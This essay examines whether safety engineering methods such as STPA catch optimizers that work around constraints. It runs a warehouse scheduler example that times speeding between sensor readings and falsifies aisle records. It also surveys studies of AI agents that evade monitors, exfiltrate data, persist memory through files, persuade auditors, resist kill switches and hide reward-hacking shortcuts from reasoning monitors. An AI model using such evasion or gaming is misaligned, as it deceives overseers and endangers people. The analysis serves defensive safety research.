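Workers can also put pressure on management by following procedures to the letter, a tactic called "work-to-rule" that can make productivity collapse. It works because written rules are incomplete, and people normally use their judgement to fill the gaps.

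Leveson's main example of drift is the Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal, India. In December 1984 it released methyl isocyanate, a toxic gas, and killed thousands of people. The Indian government blamed improper maintenance. A worker had left out a slip disk, a barrier inside the pipework, during pipe washing. But for years before the accident, Union Carbide and its Indian subsidiary had been cutting costs by eliminating refrigeration, postponing maintenance, reducing the workforce and changing the policy for replacing workers on a shift.

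When the gas escaped at Bhopal, the refrigeration system, flare tower, vent scrubber, alarms and water curtain were all out of operation. Leveson argues in her 2011 book that this looks like a coincidence only to someone who considers that night in isolation. A calculation supports her. If each of five safeguards were independently out of action one day in ten, all five would be out together on about one day in 100,000, or once in 270 years. The same pressure to save money acted on all of the plant's safeguards, so they were not independent.

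She also argues that if the worker had fitted the slip disk, something else would have set off the disaster. Nobody can test that claim, but a similar leak with less serious consequences the year before makes it more believable.

Leveson turned these observations into instructions for analysts. In her book, the last part of STPA is to consider how each control could degrade over time. For example, an interlock might cut the power to high-energy equipment when someone opens its door, and a designer might add a light to show operators whether the power is off. Leveson warns that operators may bypass the light if it slows them down or they don't understand its purpose. She wants analysts to write down the assumption that operators will use the light, and auditors to check that assumption later.

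An analysis for NASA comes even closer to the problem of optimizers. After the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*, NASA gave designated engineers the authority to approve or refuse exceptions to technical requirements. Leveson's group at MIT applied STPA to the new arrangement. Before any accident under that arrangement, they identified the risk that reviews would take so long that other engineers would start to ignore the need for approval and work around the person responsible.

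Leveson (2004), in *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk*, applied STPA to the public water system of Ontario, Canada, and added simulation models of how feedback changes the system over time. The aim was to help managers detect a drift towards higher risk while the system was running.

### How safety measures go wrong

In *Archetypes for Organisational Safety*, Marais and Leveson describe patterns that recur when organizations become less safe. They draw each pattern as a set of feedback loops, in which a change either reinforces itself or causes a response that counteracts it.

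| Pattern | What happens |
|---|---|
| Stagnant safety practices | New technology improves performance faster than people learn to understand its risks |
| Decreasing safety consciousness | A programme eliminates so many small incidents that people lose their awareness of danger |
| Side effects of fixes | A response to a safety problem provokes behaviour that makes the problem worse |
| Fixing symptoms | A repair prevents one accident from recurring but leaves the underlying cause in place |
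| Eroding safety | Success breeds complacency, or outside pressure leads people to lower their safety goals |

The third pattern often begins with poor maintenance. Managers respond with more detailed procedures and closer supervision. Workers may take this as mistrust and comply blindly, or even maliciously, with flawed procedures. If managers also discipline individuals, everyone has a reason to hide problems.

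When the US Federal Aviation Administration gave pilots who reported near-collisions immunity from prosecution, the number of reports tripled. When it withdrew the immunity, the number fell to about a sixth. The number of reports depended on pilots' incentives to report, so it was a poor guide to the number of near-collisions.

Some companies reward the workers who report the fewest incidents. Marais and Leveson explain that this encourages people to conceal small accidents and near misses. Reported incidents fall, managers conclude that the site is becoming safer, and they lose the information they would need to correct the mistake. Marais and Leveson cite a study of the California construction industry that found such schemes could reduce safety. This is specification gaming by people, and like the warehouse's plan C, it corrupts the records that overseers rely on.

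The fourth pattern resembles the nearest-unblocked-strategy problem. Suppose investigators blame poor maintenance for an aircraft's rudder failure, and the airline improves its rudder procedures. If managers are still pressing the mechanics to work faster, the mechanics may save time on some other part. Marais and Leveson expect symptoms to keep appearing in different forms until someone deals with the cause.

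They call their set of patterns preliminary and support it with examples, so an analyst can't use it to judge how common each pattern is. But it shows that safety engineers have described both the gaming of a measure and the failure of repeated patches.

### Planning for intelligent attackers

Unlike the managers at Bhopal, who did not want a gas leak, an attacker wants the loss and searches for a way to cause it. Young and Leveson (2013), in *Systems thinking for safety and security*, extended STPA to cover attackers. Their version, STPA-Sec, follows the same steps, except that in the last one analysts write loss scenarios for deliberate acts as well as accidents.

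Accidental and deliberate causes fit in one analysis because they often have the same effect. A controller that receives a false sensor reading may issue the same dangerous command whether the sensor broke or an intruder faked the signal. Young and Leveson therefore focus on the system structure that lets a threat cause a loss, rather than on the threat itself. This is convenient for analyzing optimizers, because the analyst doesn't have to decide whether software has intentions.

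Researchers have recently applied the method to systems that contain AI. *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) describes a wargame about drones that guard the perimeter of a military base. An AI agent lets one human operator supervise the whole swarm, and a computer vision model looks for intruders. A blue team used STPA-Sec to anticipate attacks and choose defences. A red team, which had incomplete knowledge of the system, used a modified version to plan attacks.

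The teams named the same four losses but ranked them differently. The red team put the loss of sensitive information first, and the blue team put it last. Their lists of hazards also largely agreed, though the blue team overlooked the possibility of a drone becoming uncontrollable.

The red team devised 21 attacks, 20 of them relevant to the actual system. The blue team had anticipated 10 of the 21. Ten attacks succeeded at least in part. An attempt to disguise intruders as friendly forces failed because the blue team had planned for friendly forces to carry tags that the drones could recognise. Another attack succeeded by exploiting only behaviour the drones' designers intended. The drones automatically left their planned route to investigate ambiguous signals, so the attackers could generate such signals to draw them away from the real intrusion.

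This was a single exercise, and the outcome of at least one attack was uncertain without a practical test, so the percentages are weak evidence about other systems. Still, a team trained to think about intelligent opponents missed about half of what another team found with less information. Walsh and colleagues see such wargames as a way to assess how complete a set of defences is.

STPA-Sec also provides the best argument that safety engineering has no blind spot for components that optimize around constraints. A defence that stops an attacker who wants to cause a loss should also stop a component that is indifferent to the loss, provided both have the same abilities and access. An engineer who has planned for the worst attacker would then have little more to fear from an optimizer.

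### What carries over to an optimizer

The first difficulty with that argument is that an optimizer has more access than the red team had. The red team had to work out what the system did and find a way to influence it from outside. An optimizer is already part of the control structure, and other components carry out its commands by design. The designers can't shut it out because the mission depends on it. But security engineers do plan for insiders, so they can deal with this difference by assuming an attacker with more access.

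The starting point of the search matters more. Attackers begin with a loss and work backwards, which is why the two teams could produce the same list of losses. An optimizer begins with its score, and harm is only a by-product of some of its options. In the wargame, the AI agent was a target for the attackers to deceive. If its designers had trained it to keep false alarms low, it might have learned to patrol where ambiguous signals are rare, and a team playing an intruder would have had no particular reason to think of that. To find such routes, a wargame would need another team that tries to raise the agent's score within the rules, whether or not a loss follows.

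Rasmussen's model is closer to this situation because his workers, like an optimizer, do not seek accidents. He also assumes that analysts know people will drift towards lower cost and less effort. Analysts often know an optimizer's direction more exactly, because someone has written down its objective. Based on Bhopal, they can also look first at safeguards that are expensive to maintain and whose absence has no immediate effect.

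But Leveson's inference from "optimization" to "predictable" is sound only for the direction of the behaviour, not for the specific workaround. Anyone could predict that the warehouse scheduler would try to move more parcels, but predicting plan C requires someone to realise that the aisle records could be wrong. Analysts can often guess which steps a hurried worker will skip, because they have been in a hurry themselves. They have no similar experience to draw on with a search algorithm, which may also compare far more options than a work crew ever tries. This is a difference of degree, but it is large enough that a method will fail if it depends on people naming each workaround in advance.

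Software can also drift into danger faster than people do, though the difference is one of degree. Rasmussen already worried that technology changes faster than management, and management faster than the law. If a work crew takes two years to drift into danger, an annual audit might catch it halfway. A scheduler that revises its plans every minute could make the same change between two audits. Engineers can respond by monitoring the component automatically or by running it in simulation before deploying it.

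The optimizer may not drift at all, which is a harder problem. Rasmussen's workers approach the boundary in small steps, and Leveson hopes to detect the approach through leading indicators, which are early signs of rising risk. A planner compares whole plans before acting, so it can switch from a safe plan to a harmful one as soon as the harmful one becomes available, with no near misses in between. A trained component may reach the boundary during training, so it is already there when operators receive it, and its behaviour looks stable. Indicators that rely on gradual change would give no warning in either case. Leveson's rule that analysts should repeat STPA whenever a design change is planned offers some protection, as long as they count a new constraint, a new data connection or a further round of training as a change.

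The people in these studies also mostly share the purpose of the rules. Even those who cut corners usually want to avoid a disaster. Leveson writes that most people are not malicious and are doing their best with the information they have. Rasmussen includes the risk of failure among the things that guide a worker's search, and the operators of a chemical plant would breathe the gas if it leaked. Still, Rasmussen tells analysts to ask whether decision makers are committed to safety, and Marais and Leveson describe workers who follow the letter of a rule but ignore its intention.

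An optimizer has no such concern unless its objective or training supplies one. It resembles a workforce that always works to rule, except that it exploits gaps in the rules to raise its score rather than to slow production. This difference in kind undermines some standard remedies. Marais and Leveson recommend explaining the purpose of a safety programme, because employees who understand it are more likely to comply with its intent. An explanation won't change the behaviour of a component whose choices depend only on parcels per hour. Rasmussen's advice to make the boundary visible helps workers stay clear of danger, but it could backfire with an optimizer. For example, a scheduler that learns exactly when a sensor takes its readings can speed up between them.

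Leveson's comparison of human and automated controllers is the clearest sign of a blind spot. In her 2011 book she writes, following her colleague John Thomas, that automated systems have "basically static control algorithms", apart from periodic updates, whereas humans change theirs in response to feedback and new goals. In her example, a car's cruise control adjusts the throttle by a fixed formula, while a driver experiments with the car and learns how to get the best out of it. STAMP's account of adaptation therefore applies to people and organizations, and an analyst who follows the book would assume that software stays the same until someone modifies it.

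This is reasonable for cruise control, but the warehouse scheduler shows why it fails for an optimizer. The scheduler's algorithm is static too, yet it switched from plan A to plan B with no change to its code. An analyst who classifies the scheduler as ordinary automation will check whether it obeys the new rule and find that it does. To find plan B as well, the analyst has to ask how the scheduler will get its work done once the rule is in its way, as Leveson asks of operators and engineers.

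## An optimizing component taken through a hazard analysis

The warehouse scheduler is a convenient test case for STPA because its harmful plans are already known. Plan A is obviously dangerous. Plans B and C are the workarounds, and a good hazard analysis should lead an analyst to both before the warehouse opens. A full study would cover several losses and dozens of commands, but one loss, one hazard and two unsafe control actions are enough to show where the workarounds arise.

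### From the loss to the constraint

The loss is the death or injury of a staff member. The analyst then draws the system boundary. Leveson and Thomas recommend including the parts that the designers have some control over and treating the rest as environment. At a nuclear power plant, for example, the release of radioactive material is inside the boundary, while the wind and the location of the nearest city are outside it. The warehouse's vehicles, sensors, aisle records, scheduler and safety software go inside, because the company bought or built them and can reconfigure them. A person who steps out from behind a shelf is part of the environment.

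A hazard must describe a state of the whole system, such as a vehicle traveling above the speed limit in an aisle where a person is present. A speed sensor failure would not qualify because it describes only one component. Inverting the hazard gives the safety constraint that a vehicle must not travel above the speed limit in an aisle where a person is present.

Plans A, B and C all violate this constraint, so the first step of the analysis covers all three. The problem arises later, when someone turns the constraint into a rule that software can check. The warehouse designer's rule was that no sensor may register a vehicle above the limit in an aisle recorded as occupied. This rule substitutes the registered speed for the real speed, and the occupancy record for the actual presence of a person. Plan B exploits the first substitution and plan C the second.

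### The control structure

For the second step, suppose a separate program, the safety supervisor, enforces the rule. It compares speed readings with aisle records and sends the scheduler a slow order whenever a vehicle exceeds the limit in an occupied aisle. Slow orders reduce output, so plan A no longer has an advantage. Staff enter the aisles to pick goods, and the records show an aisle as occupied while it has an open picking job.

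```
+----------------------------------------------------+
|                 WAREHOUSE MANAGER                  |
+----------------------------------------------------+
    |  speed limit,             ^  parcels per hour,
    v  scheduler's objective    |  incident reports
+----------------------------------------------------+
|                 SAFETY SUPERVISOR                  |
|   process model: vehicle speeds, occupied aisles   |
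+----------------------------------------------------+
    |  slow order               ^             ^
    v                           |             |
+--------------------------+    |             |
|        SCHEDULER         |    |  speed      |  aisle
+--------------------------+    |  readings   |  records
    |  routes,     ^            |             |
    v  speeds      | positions  |             |
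+----------------------------------------------------+
|                VEHICLES AND AISLES                 |
+----------------------------------------------------+
```

Downward arrows are commands and upward arrows are feedback. The manager sets the speed limit that the supervisor enforces and the objective that the scheduler maximizes. The supervisor's process model includes how fast each vehicle is moving and which aisles are occupied. The supervisor sends a slow order only when both variables indicate that one is needed, so an error in either can prevent it.

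### Two unsafe commands

In the third step, the analyst takes each command and asks whether a hazard could follow from withholding it, from giving it, from giving it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or from stopping it too soon or continuing it too long. In the fourth, the analyst looks for causes. Two of the results concern the workarounds:

| | Unsafe control action | Loss scenario |
|---|---|---|
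| 1 | The scheduler commands a speed above the limit while a person is in the aisle | Fast driving moves more parcels per hour, and the objective counts nothing else |
| 2 | The supervisor sends no slow order while a vehicle exceeds the limit in an aisle where a person is present | Plan B: the vehicle accelerates after one speed reading and brakes before the next, so every reading is below the limit |
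| | | Plan C: the scheduler closes a picking job early, so the record shows an empty aisle |

Leveson and Thomas say that an unsafe control action must describe the true state of the world, not what the controller believes about it. For example, if the analyst wrote "in an aisle recorded as occupied", the analysis would miss plan C, because the aisle is recorded as empty.

The problem in Plan B is the speed feedback. The sensors work correctly and every reading is true, but Plan B fits well under correct but misleading information, which Leveson and Thomas list among the possible causes of bad feedback. Their example is a wheel-speed sensor that reads zero because the wheels have locked, although the aircraft is still moving. The problem in Plan C is the supervisor's process model, which shows the aisle as empty while someone is standing in it.

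A complete loss scenario explains why the feedback was wrong. In the handbook's aircraft example, the brake controller receives no signal of touchdown, and the possible explanations include a wet runway, a delay from signal filtering, a crosswind landing and failed sensors. A security analyst would add an adversary who fakes the signal or cuts the sensors' power. An analyst following this pattern for the aisle records would list a network delay, a picker who forgot to open a job, and perhaps an intruder who altered the records. It would be easy to miss a scheduler that closes jobs early to free up aisles, because it is neither malfunctioning nor an intruder.

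### What "worst case" covers

A hazard is defined in terms of worst-case conditions in the environment, so the analyst imagines the wind blowing towards the city, or the picker stepping out at the wrong moment. The analyst doesn't assume the worst of parts inside the system boundary, because designers can specify how those parts should behave and redesign any that behave differently. This is reasonable for a valve. The scheduler is also inside the boundary, but its designers specified only an objective, and it chooses whichever plan scores best.

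Developers of trained systems have noticed the same difficulty. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applied STPA to three AI systems, working closely with their developers. The developers controlled the data and the design choices but could see and control little of what the models had learned, so a boundary around the model itself was of limited use. Rismani and colleagues instead drew their boundaries around the processes of developing and using a model.

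Leveson and Thomas apply worst-case reasoning to parts inside the system boundary. Under their rule, a safeguard never justifies leaving an unsafe command out of the analysis. The scheduler's unsafe speed command therefore stays on the list even when the supervisor, a safeguard against speeding, is working, and the analyst still has to examine the scheduler.

STPA also requires no estimate of likelihood, so once an analyst has thought of plan B, it stays on the list. Analysts who rank scenarios by probability could easily drop it by assuming that the vehicle speeds at moments unrelated to the sensors. If the vehicle exceeds the limit half the time and passes ten independent readings on its way down an aisle, the chance that all ten miss its speeding is only 1 in 1,024 under that assumption. But if the scheduler times the acceleration to fall between readings, all ten miss it every time. Leveson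 and Thomas report that teams on real projects often dismiss hazards with perfectly reasonable causes as marginal or extremely unlikely.

But assuming the worst about a known scenario is different from searching the component's options for new ones. An analyst could ask three questions about a constraint:

1. If the system enters this state, could conditions outside it cause a loss?
2. Does any plan that the constraint still permits create a hazard?
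3. Does the highest-scoring permitted plan create a hazard?

The definition of a hazard covers only the first question. Answering the second means treating the scheduler as unpredictable, like the weather, and doesn't require knowing its objective. Answering the third means predicting what the scheduler will do, which requires the scores. With plans A and B blocked, the answer to both the second and third questions is yes, because of plan C. If the safe plan D moved 115 parcels per hour instead of 95, it would outscore plan C, and the third answer would change to no while the second stayed yes.

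An analyst could build the second question into STPA by moving the scheduler outside the system boundary. Its behaviour would then count as part of the environment, and the worst case would cover it automatically. But analysts do not write requirements for the environment, so the analysis would omit the scheduler's objective, which is one of the things the company can most easily change.

### Influences missing from the diagram

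A control structure shows the channels that designers provide for commands and information. Leveson and Thomas acknowledge that it usually leaves out purely physical relationships, such as how close two components are or how a fire would spread between them. An optimizer can benefit from any influence it has, including influence that the control structure doesn't show.

In the warehouse diagram, the aisle records go straight from the aisles to the supervisor. Suppose the software upgrade that made plan C possible lets the scheduler close picking jobs. The scheduler can now change the records, but an analyst who relies on last year's diagram will see no arrow from the scheduler to the records.

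If the analyst does draw the arrow, STPA performs surprisingly well. "Close job" becomes a command from the scheduler to the record system, and the analyst checks it against the four categories. One category, a command given too early, leads almost directly to the scenario in which the scheduler closes a picking job while the picker is still in the aisle. This is plan C, and the analyst can find it without any insight into how optimizers behave.

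Leveson and Thomas call the four categories "provably complete", meaning that every unsafe control action falls into one of them. The claim is plausible, since a controller either gives a command or withholds it, and a command can be wrong in itself, in its timing or in its duration. But the categories are complete only for the commands on the diagram, and knowing that they are complete doesn't help an analyst find a particular unsafe action. They also don't identify commands missing from the diagram or the causes of unsafe ones.

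The handbook's fourth step can catch some errors in the diagram. If an analyst mistakes a command for feedback, this step should still uncover the problem, because the analyst then considers what happens when that feedback is missing or late. A missing arrow is a more serious error, but the analyst may still notice it, because the step requires tracing bad feedback to its source. An analyst who asks where the aisle records come from will probably learn that the scheduler closes jobs.

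In Plan B, the scheduler commands speeds, the vehicles follow them, and the sensors take readings, all through channels already on the diagram. The scheduler doesn't need a representation of the sensors to arrive at this plan. Slow orders reduce parcel throughput, and some ways of timing the acceleration lead to fewer slow orders, so a search that tries enough timings will find them. The analyst has all the facts needed to identify the plan but could still overlook it.

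### After the constraint is in place

In STPA, the analyst inverts each hazard and each unsafe control action to produce constraints, then passes these to the designers. None of the four steps is devoted to how a component's behaviour will change once the designers constrain it.

One of the handbook's examples shows the omission. If each airline could optimize its schedule without restriction, all of them might try to land in Chicago at 5 p.m. Air traffic control prevents chaos by managing the traffic as a whole, even though some aircraft then fly less than ideal routes. The airlines are optimizers, and the controller constrains them. An analyst interested in workarounds would also ask how the airlines will rearrange their schedules to get the most out of their slots.

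The natural reply is that STPA is iterative, so analysts would repeat the steps after such a change. Once the designer adds the speeding rule, it becomes part of the supervisor's control algorithm. On the next pass, the analyst should check that algorithm for flaws and could find plan B or plan C.

Iteration therefore gives the analyst a chance to find a workaround, but the analyst asks the same questions of the amended design as of the original. Data from a trial may not help either. The sensors register no vehicle above the limit under either plan B or plan D, so the rule appears to work to someone who looks only at the safety data. They would need the output figures to tell the two plans apart.

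Repeated analysis also takes time, though perhaps less than its reputation suggests. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) cites a pilot study at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects. Fixing those defects would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That is worth the time for a software service, but it is too slow to keep up with the scheduler.

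### Recording a scenario and finding it

STPA can accommodate plans B and C once someone has thought of them. That is a fair point in the method's defense, but it doesn't show whether the procedure would have led an analyst to think of them.

Leveson and Thomas describe an accident that shows the difference. A US Navy pilot on a ferry flight carried out a planned test by aiming a dummy missile at the aircraft ahead and firing. The software was designed to substitute a better-placed missile if the chosen one was poorly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a live missile instead. The software was a very simple optimizer that selected missiles by position, regardless of whether they were live. Apparently nobody involved knew that it could make substitutions. The handbook presents this as an accident in which no component failed, and STPA can easily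 describe it. But to predict it, an analyst would first have had to learn that the software selected among missiles, and then ask which one it would select.

The developers of STPA have worked on this problem themselves. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, teaches a more structured version of the fourth step, partly to help new analysts who get stuck and partly to make the results depend less on who does the work. It sorts scenarios into four classes:

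- The controller receives adequate information but still acts unsafely.
- The controller acts unsafely because its information is inadequate.
- The controller acts safely, but the controlled process receives something else.
- The process receives a safe command but behaves as if it had received an unsafe one.

Thomas reports that users have tested the approach for eight years, in fields including nuclear power, spaceflight and aviation, and that it found overlooked scenarios or causes in every case. His slides don't give the numbers. If the report is right, it supports the new version, but it also means that analysts using earlier versions of STPA missed scenarios that the method could have covered.

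The first class comes closest to dealing with optimizers. The analyst supposes that the controller's information was correct and asks why it would still make this decision. Possible answers include the controller's responsibilities, which Thomas says may be fixed, supplied in real time, or developed and changed by the controller itself. For the scheduler's unsafe speed command, the answer is that fast driving scores best. The analysis then includes the objective, which an analyst checking only for faulty sensors might never have considered.

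The analyst still starts from an unsafe command and works back to the reason for it. But a workaround starts from the new rule and the objective and leads to a command that nobody has listed yet. The analyst would find the workaround by using Thomas's question to ask what the scheduler would do next, with the rule already in force.

### Published analyses of AI systems

Rismani and colleagues chose three systems that differ in how they learn and how people use them. The first, from the Netherlands, used linear regression to warn doctors of sepsis in premature babies. The second, from Canada, used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, to set insulin doses for people with diabetes. The third was a group of image generators that artists used to draw storyboards. From this work they produced guidelines called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems).

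They found that the third step of STPA needed little modification, but that the control structure was harder to draw. Parts of an AI system can change roles. The sepsis warning, for example, is advice as long as doctors are free to ignore it, but becomes a controller if the hospital requires them to act on it.

PHASE also adds a class of loss scenario that Rismani and colleagues say traditional STPA does not typically consider, because its users have applied it to systems with fixed capabilities. In these scenarios, retraining, an update or a wider range of uses changes what the system can do, and the existing safeguards become inadequate. The upgrade that lets the scheduler close picking jobs is one example. An analyst using PHASE would have good reason to re-examine the scheduler after the upgrade, and so a better chance of finding plan C.

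It would help less with plan B, which the scheduler can adopt without any new capability. The insulin system was the closest of the three to an optimizer, since a learning algorithm adjusted its doses to earn reward. Rismani and colleagues treat the reward model as part of the controller's algorithm, so the objective has a place in their diagrams. But their example of an unsafe control action is a pump that fails to release enough insulin, a malfunction that could also happen to a pump with no learning algorithm.

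None of their cases involved an AI agent that carries out long tasks on its own. They also warn that the method is flexible enough for careless analysts to leave out whatever they prefer not to examine. They suggest that several analysts with different backgrounds work separately and compare their lists. If the system includes an optimizer, at least one analyst should understand how the optimizer searches.

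*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* addresses the component's goals more directly. It provides a table of prompts to help analysts in the later steps of STPA think of ways an AI might cause trouble. In one row, the AI has goals its designers didn't intend, and it complies with a kill switch command only when doing so serves those goals or doesn't interfere with them. Elsewhere, the paper describes an AI that manipulates the information its controllers receive, and another that avoids a command by claiming that the person giving it is an impostor.

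These prompts would lead an analyst much further than a list of sensor faults would. Plan C resembles the manipulation of feedback. Another of the paper's scenarios fits the scheduler even better. In it, the controller believes that training has optimized the AI for one thing, but the reward measures something slightly different, and tests fail to distinguish the two. Here, the manager wants parcels moved safely, but the scheduler's objective counts only parcels.

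Even so, the table does not cover how workarounds arise. The paper attributes inadequate constraints to misconceptions at the start or to later changes in technology, threats or capabilities, and does not mention that a constraint may fail because the component responds to it. The row about the kill switch concerns an AI that disobeys, so it does not cover the scheduler, which obeys every slow order it receives but arranges to receive fewer of them.

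The paper identifies wrong goals as a cause of accidents but places alignment, the problem of giving an AI the goals its designers intend, outside its scope. It justifies using STPA partly by comparing AI systems with people, since both may act deceptively and STPA already deals with human organizations. But it adds that speed, optimization pressure and the scale of deception "may be qualitatively different between humans and AIs". If so, experience with those organizations may not show whether STPA will work for optimizers.

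Mylius provides the best published evidence that STPA can find a workaround in advance. He analyzed a hypothetical AI company in which a language model writes code and runs experiments using the company's secrets. He drew the system boundary around the whole company, including the model but not the internet. He listed six losses and focused on the loss of intellectual property. He took 18 hazards from an existing threat model, and the first was that the language model sends sensitive data to outsiders.

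From the unsafe control actions that this produced, Mylius selected four to follow through to loss scenarios:

| Unsafe control action | Loss scenario |
|---|---|
| Staff delay shutting the model down after it tries to send data out | Managers are under competitive pressure to finish urgent research |
| A command to clear the model's memory doesn't work | The reset function has a bug, and nothing verifies that the memory is empty |
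| A human auditor approves malicious code | The model has persuaded the auditor to trust it |
| The model uses file storage to keep information across memory resets | It makes small changes to files that it is allowed to edit, and reads them again later |

The last scenario is a full workaround. The company clears the model's memory between tasks so that the model cannot build up a plan. The reset works as specified, but the model still retains the information in files that the designers provided for ordinary work. Mylius traces this to the designers' false assumption that the model would use the files only for its tasks. He found the scenario by asking how a routine request for data could be unsafe, which is a standard part of the third step.

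This result counts against any claim that STPA cannot find workarounds, but it also depended on what Mylius knew at the outset. His scenario called the model the "Untrusted Agent", and the threat model included attempts to get data out. An analyst who starts with that information will consider what else a file store could hold. Few analysts would call a warehouse scheduler untrusted, because it has no access to secrets and has always carried out its instructions.

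Mylius concludes that STPA can identify causes that unstructured methods may miss. He compared his results with an earlier safety argument for the same scenario, but that argument was never meant to be exhaustive, so the comparison doesn't show how large the improvement is. He accepts that other systematic methods might have produced similar findings, and recommends a trial on a real system. He also suggests that language models could do part of the work, because STPA divides it into small, well-defined tasks. That would let analysts examine many more commands and causes than a human team has time for, which is useful when the component under analysis is searching for ways around its safety constraints.

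### AI as a component

Several engineers argue that AI safety is primarily a question about systems. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, draws on Leveson's work to argue that a well-performing AI model is not sufficient for safety, and not always necessary. His example is the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019. Faulty sensors and badly designed automation partly explain them, but a congressional inquiry also found commercial pressure, concealment and a manufacturer with too much influence over its regulator. Testing the software alone would not have revealed these problems. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, argue that attention has wrongly shifted from using AI safely to making AI itself safe.

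Jeffrey Snover, a fellow of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, took the argument furthest in 2026 after attending a STAMP workshop at MIT. In *AI Safety Is a Category Error*, he argues that only systems can be safe or unsafe, and that an AI is a component. He compares it to a hard disk. A system that stores a hospital's patient records only on that disk is unsafe, but the same disk can be part of a safe one if there are copies in several distant data centres. Engineers have long built reliable systems from unreliable parts, and Snover wants them to do the same with AI by learning its flaws and designing around them.

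His other example comes from the television comedy *Silicon Valley*, in which an app decides whether a photograph shows a hot dog. Snover argues that the system would be safe even if the model were extremely intelligent, because it can only output "hot dog" or "not hot dog". If the same model recommended diagnoses in a rural emergency room with no doctor to check them, the system would be dangerous.

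The warehouse example supports much of this. Plan C is harmful only because of how the aisle records work, and plan B only because of when the sensors take their readings. An engineer who studied the scheduler in isolation would miss both problems. The hot dog app is an easy case, though, because anyone can check its two possible outputs, whereas the scheduler chooses routes and speeds from an enormous range.

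A more serious weakness of the comparison with a hard disk is that an optimizer can find a different way to fail when the design around it changes. Engineers can measure how often a disk fails and design an array around that figure because adding a backup does not change how the disk fails. The scheduler endangers staff in one way with no rule in place and in another way under the first rule, so a measurement of its behaviour in one design may be worthless in the next. Snover admits that understanding the flaws of AI components is currently the hardest part of his programme, and calls for failure rates and thresholds that engineers can design around. For an optimizer, engineers would have to measure these with the constraints in force, and again whenever a constraint changed.

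## What training does with penalties, cost limits and action filters

In the warehouse example, the designer puts rules around a scheduler that already exists. Developers who use reinforcement learning can also impose a constraint while the system is still learning. They can subtract a penalty from the reward for each violation, set a limit on some measured cost, or install a filter that replaces forbidden actions before they take effect, and each method affects training differently.

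### When a violation still pays

A fixed penalty works like a fine. Suppose a violation adds G to the reward, a monitor detects it with probability q, and each detected violation costs P. Breaking the rule then raises the expected reward whenever

G > qP

*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyzes training in which an agent earns reward for accomplishing a mission and loses some when an imperfect monitor catches a violation. If violations yield more reward on average even after the penalties, training can favour an agent that treats safety rules as obstacles.

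In the warehouse, plan A moves 25 more parcels per hour than plan D. If the monitor detects speeding half the time and deducts 40 parcels, the expected deduction is 20, and plan A still scores higher. A deduction of 60 would make the scheduler switch to plan D. But under plan B the sensors register no speeding, so q is zero and no deduction, however large, has any effect.

Baum argues that more training can therefore make an agent less safe, by making it better at evading the monitor. A better monitor helps, but the agent may learn to evade that one too. This is an argument about incentives, so we can't infer from it how often training finds such a strategy. A learning algorithm can only reinforce behaviour that the agent tries, so an agent that never happens to commit an undetected violation won't learn to do so.

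Penalties can also fail when the gain is larger than the trainers expected. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) points out that trainers can raise a penalty when they see an agent accept it for a bigger reward, but they can't do this for stakes that never come up in training. For example, a deduction that outweighs the reward for 25 parcels might not outweigh a rush order worth 200.

The same paper argues that repeated rounds of training favour a policy (the rule by which an agent chooses its actions) that complies only where someone would notice a violation, because trainers remove the violations they notice and the rest keep earning reward. The counterargument is that always complying is simpler, and learning algorithms tend to favour simple policies. But a language model can often tell a test from real use before this training starts, so complying conditionally may not be hard to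 learn.

Training on a task can increase violations along with useful work. In one task from *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026), the reward measured verified work, and an agent could do more of it by using resources without authorization. Training increased the work done both with and without authorization, and where the agent lacked authorization, violations that raised the reward increased sharply. In another task, where the reward depended on reports about repairs, the reported score approached its maximum while progress on the actual repairs declined. Some violations also appeared on tasks where the model had shown none before training, though the rates come from only 48 attempts in each condition.

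### A penalty on written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of shortcuts. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally penalized signs of shortcuts in this reasoning. The model learned to write less about its shortcuts, and Google cites this as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

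Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the frequency of related terms, fell by 61 percent during training. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

Neither figure gives the total number of shortcuts. Suppose the model took 100 at the start, 11 silently and 89 openly. If open shortcuts fell by 61 percent, about 35 would remain. Those would make up 63.6 percent of the new total, which would be about 55. On that reading, the penalty would have coincided with a large drop in shortcuts, even though silent ones rose from 11 to about 20.

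However, the 61 percent refers to words, and a model can mention a shortcut in fewer words. Google also examined the solutions and found that characteristics associated with shortcuts became 26 percent more common. This suggests that the total number of shortcuts rose, though such characteristics are only indirect evidence.

In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the model's reasoning, its mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them. It doesn't show that the penalty caused any increase in shortcuts, because ordinary training for reward alone could have done that. The safest conclusion is that a penalty on visible reasoning can hide shortcuts without reducing them; in the inequality above, the model lowered q.

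### A limit on cost

Instead of choosing a penalty in advance, developers can set a limit and let the training algorithm find the penalty needed to enforce it. The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of a set of states, the actions available in them, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and a reward for each action. The constrained version adds a cost for each action and a limit d. The learning algorithm looks for the policy that will

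maximize J_R subject to J_C ≤ d

where J_R is the expected total reward and J_C the expected total cost. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls the Lagrangian method often the most practical way to train such policies. The algorithm subtracts λ times the cost from the reward, improves the policy, measures the cost, and then adjusts λ:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

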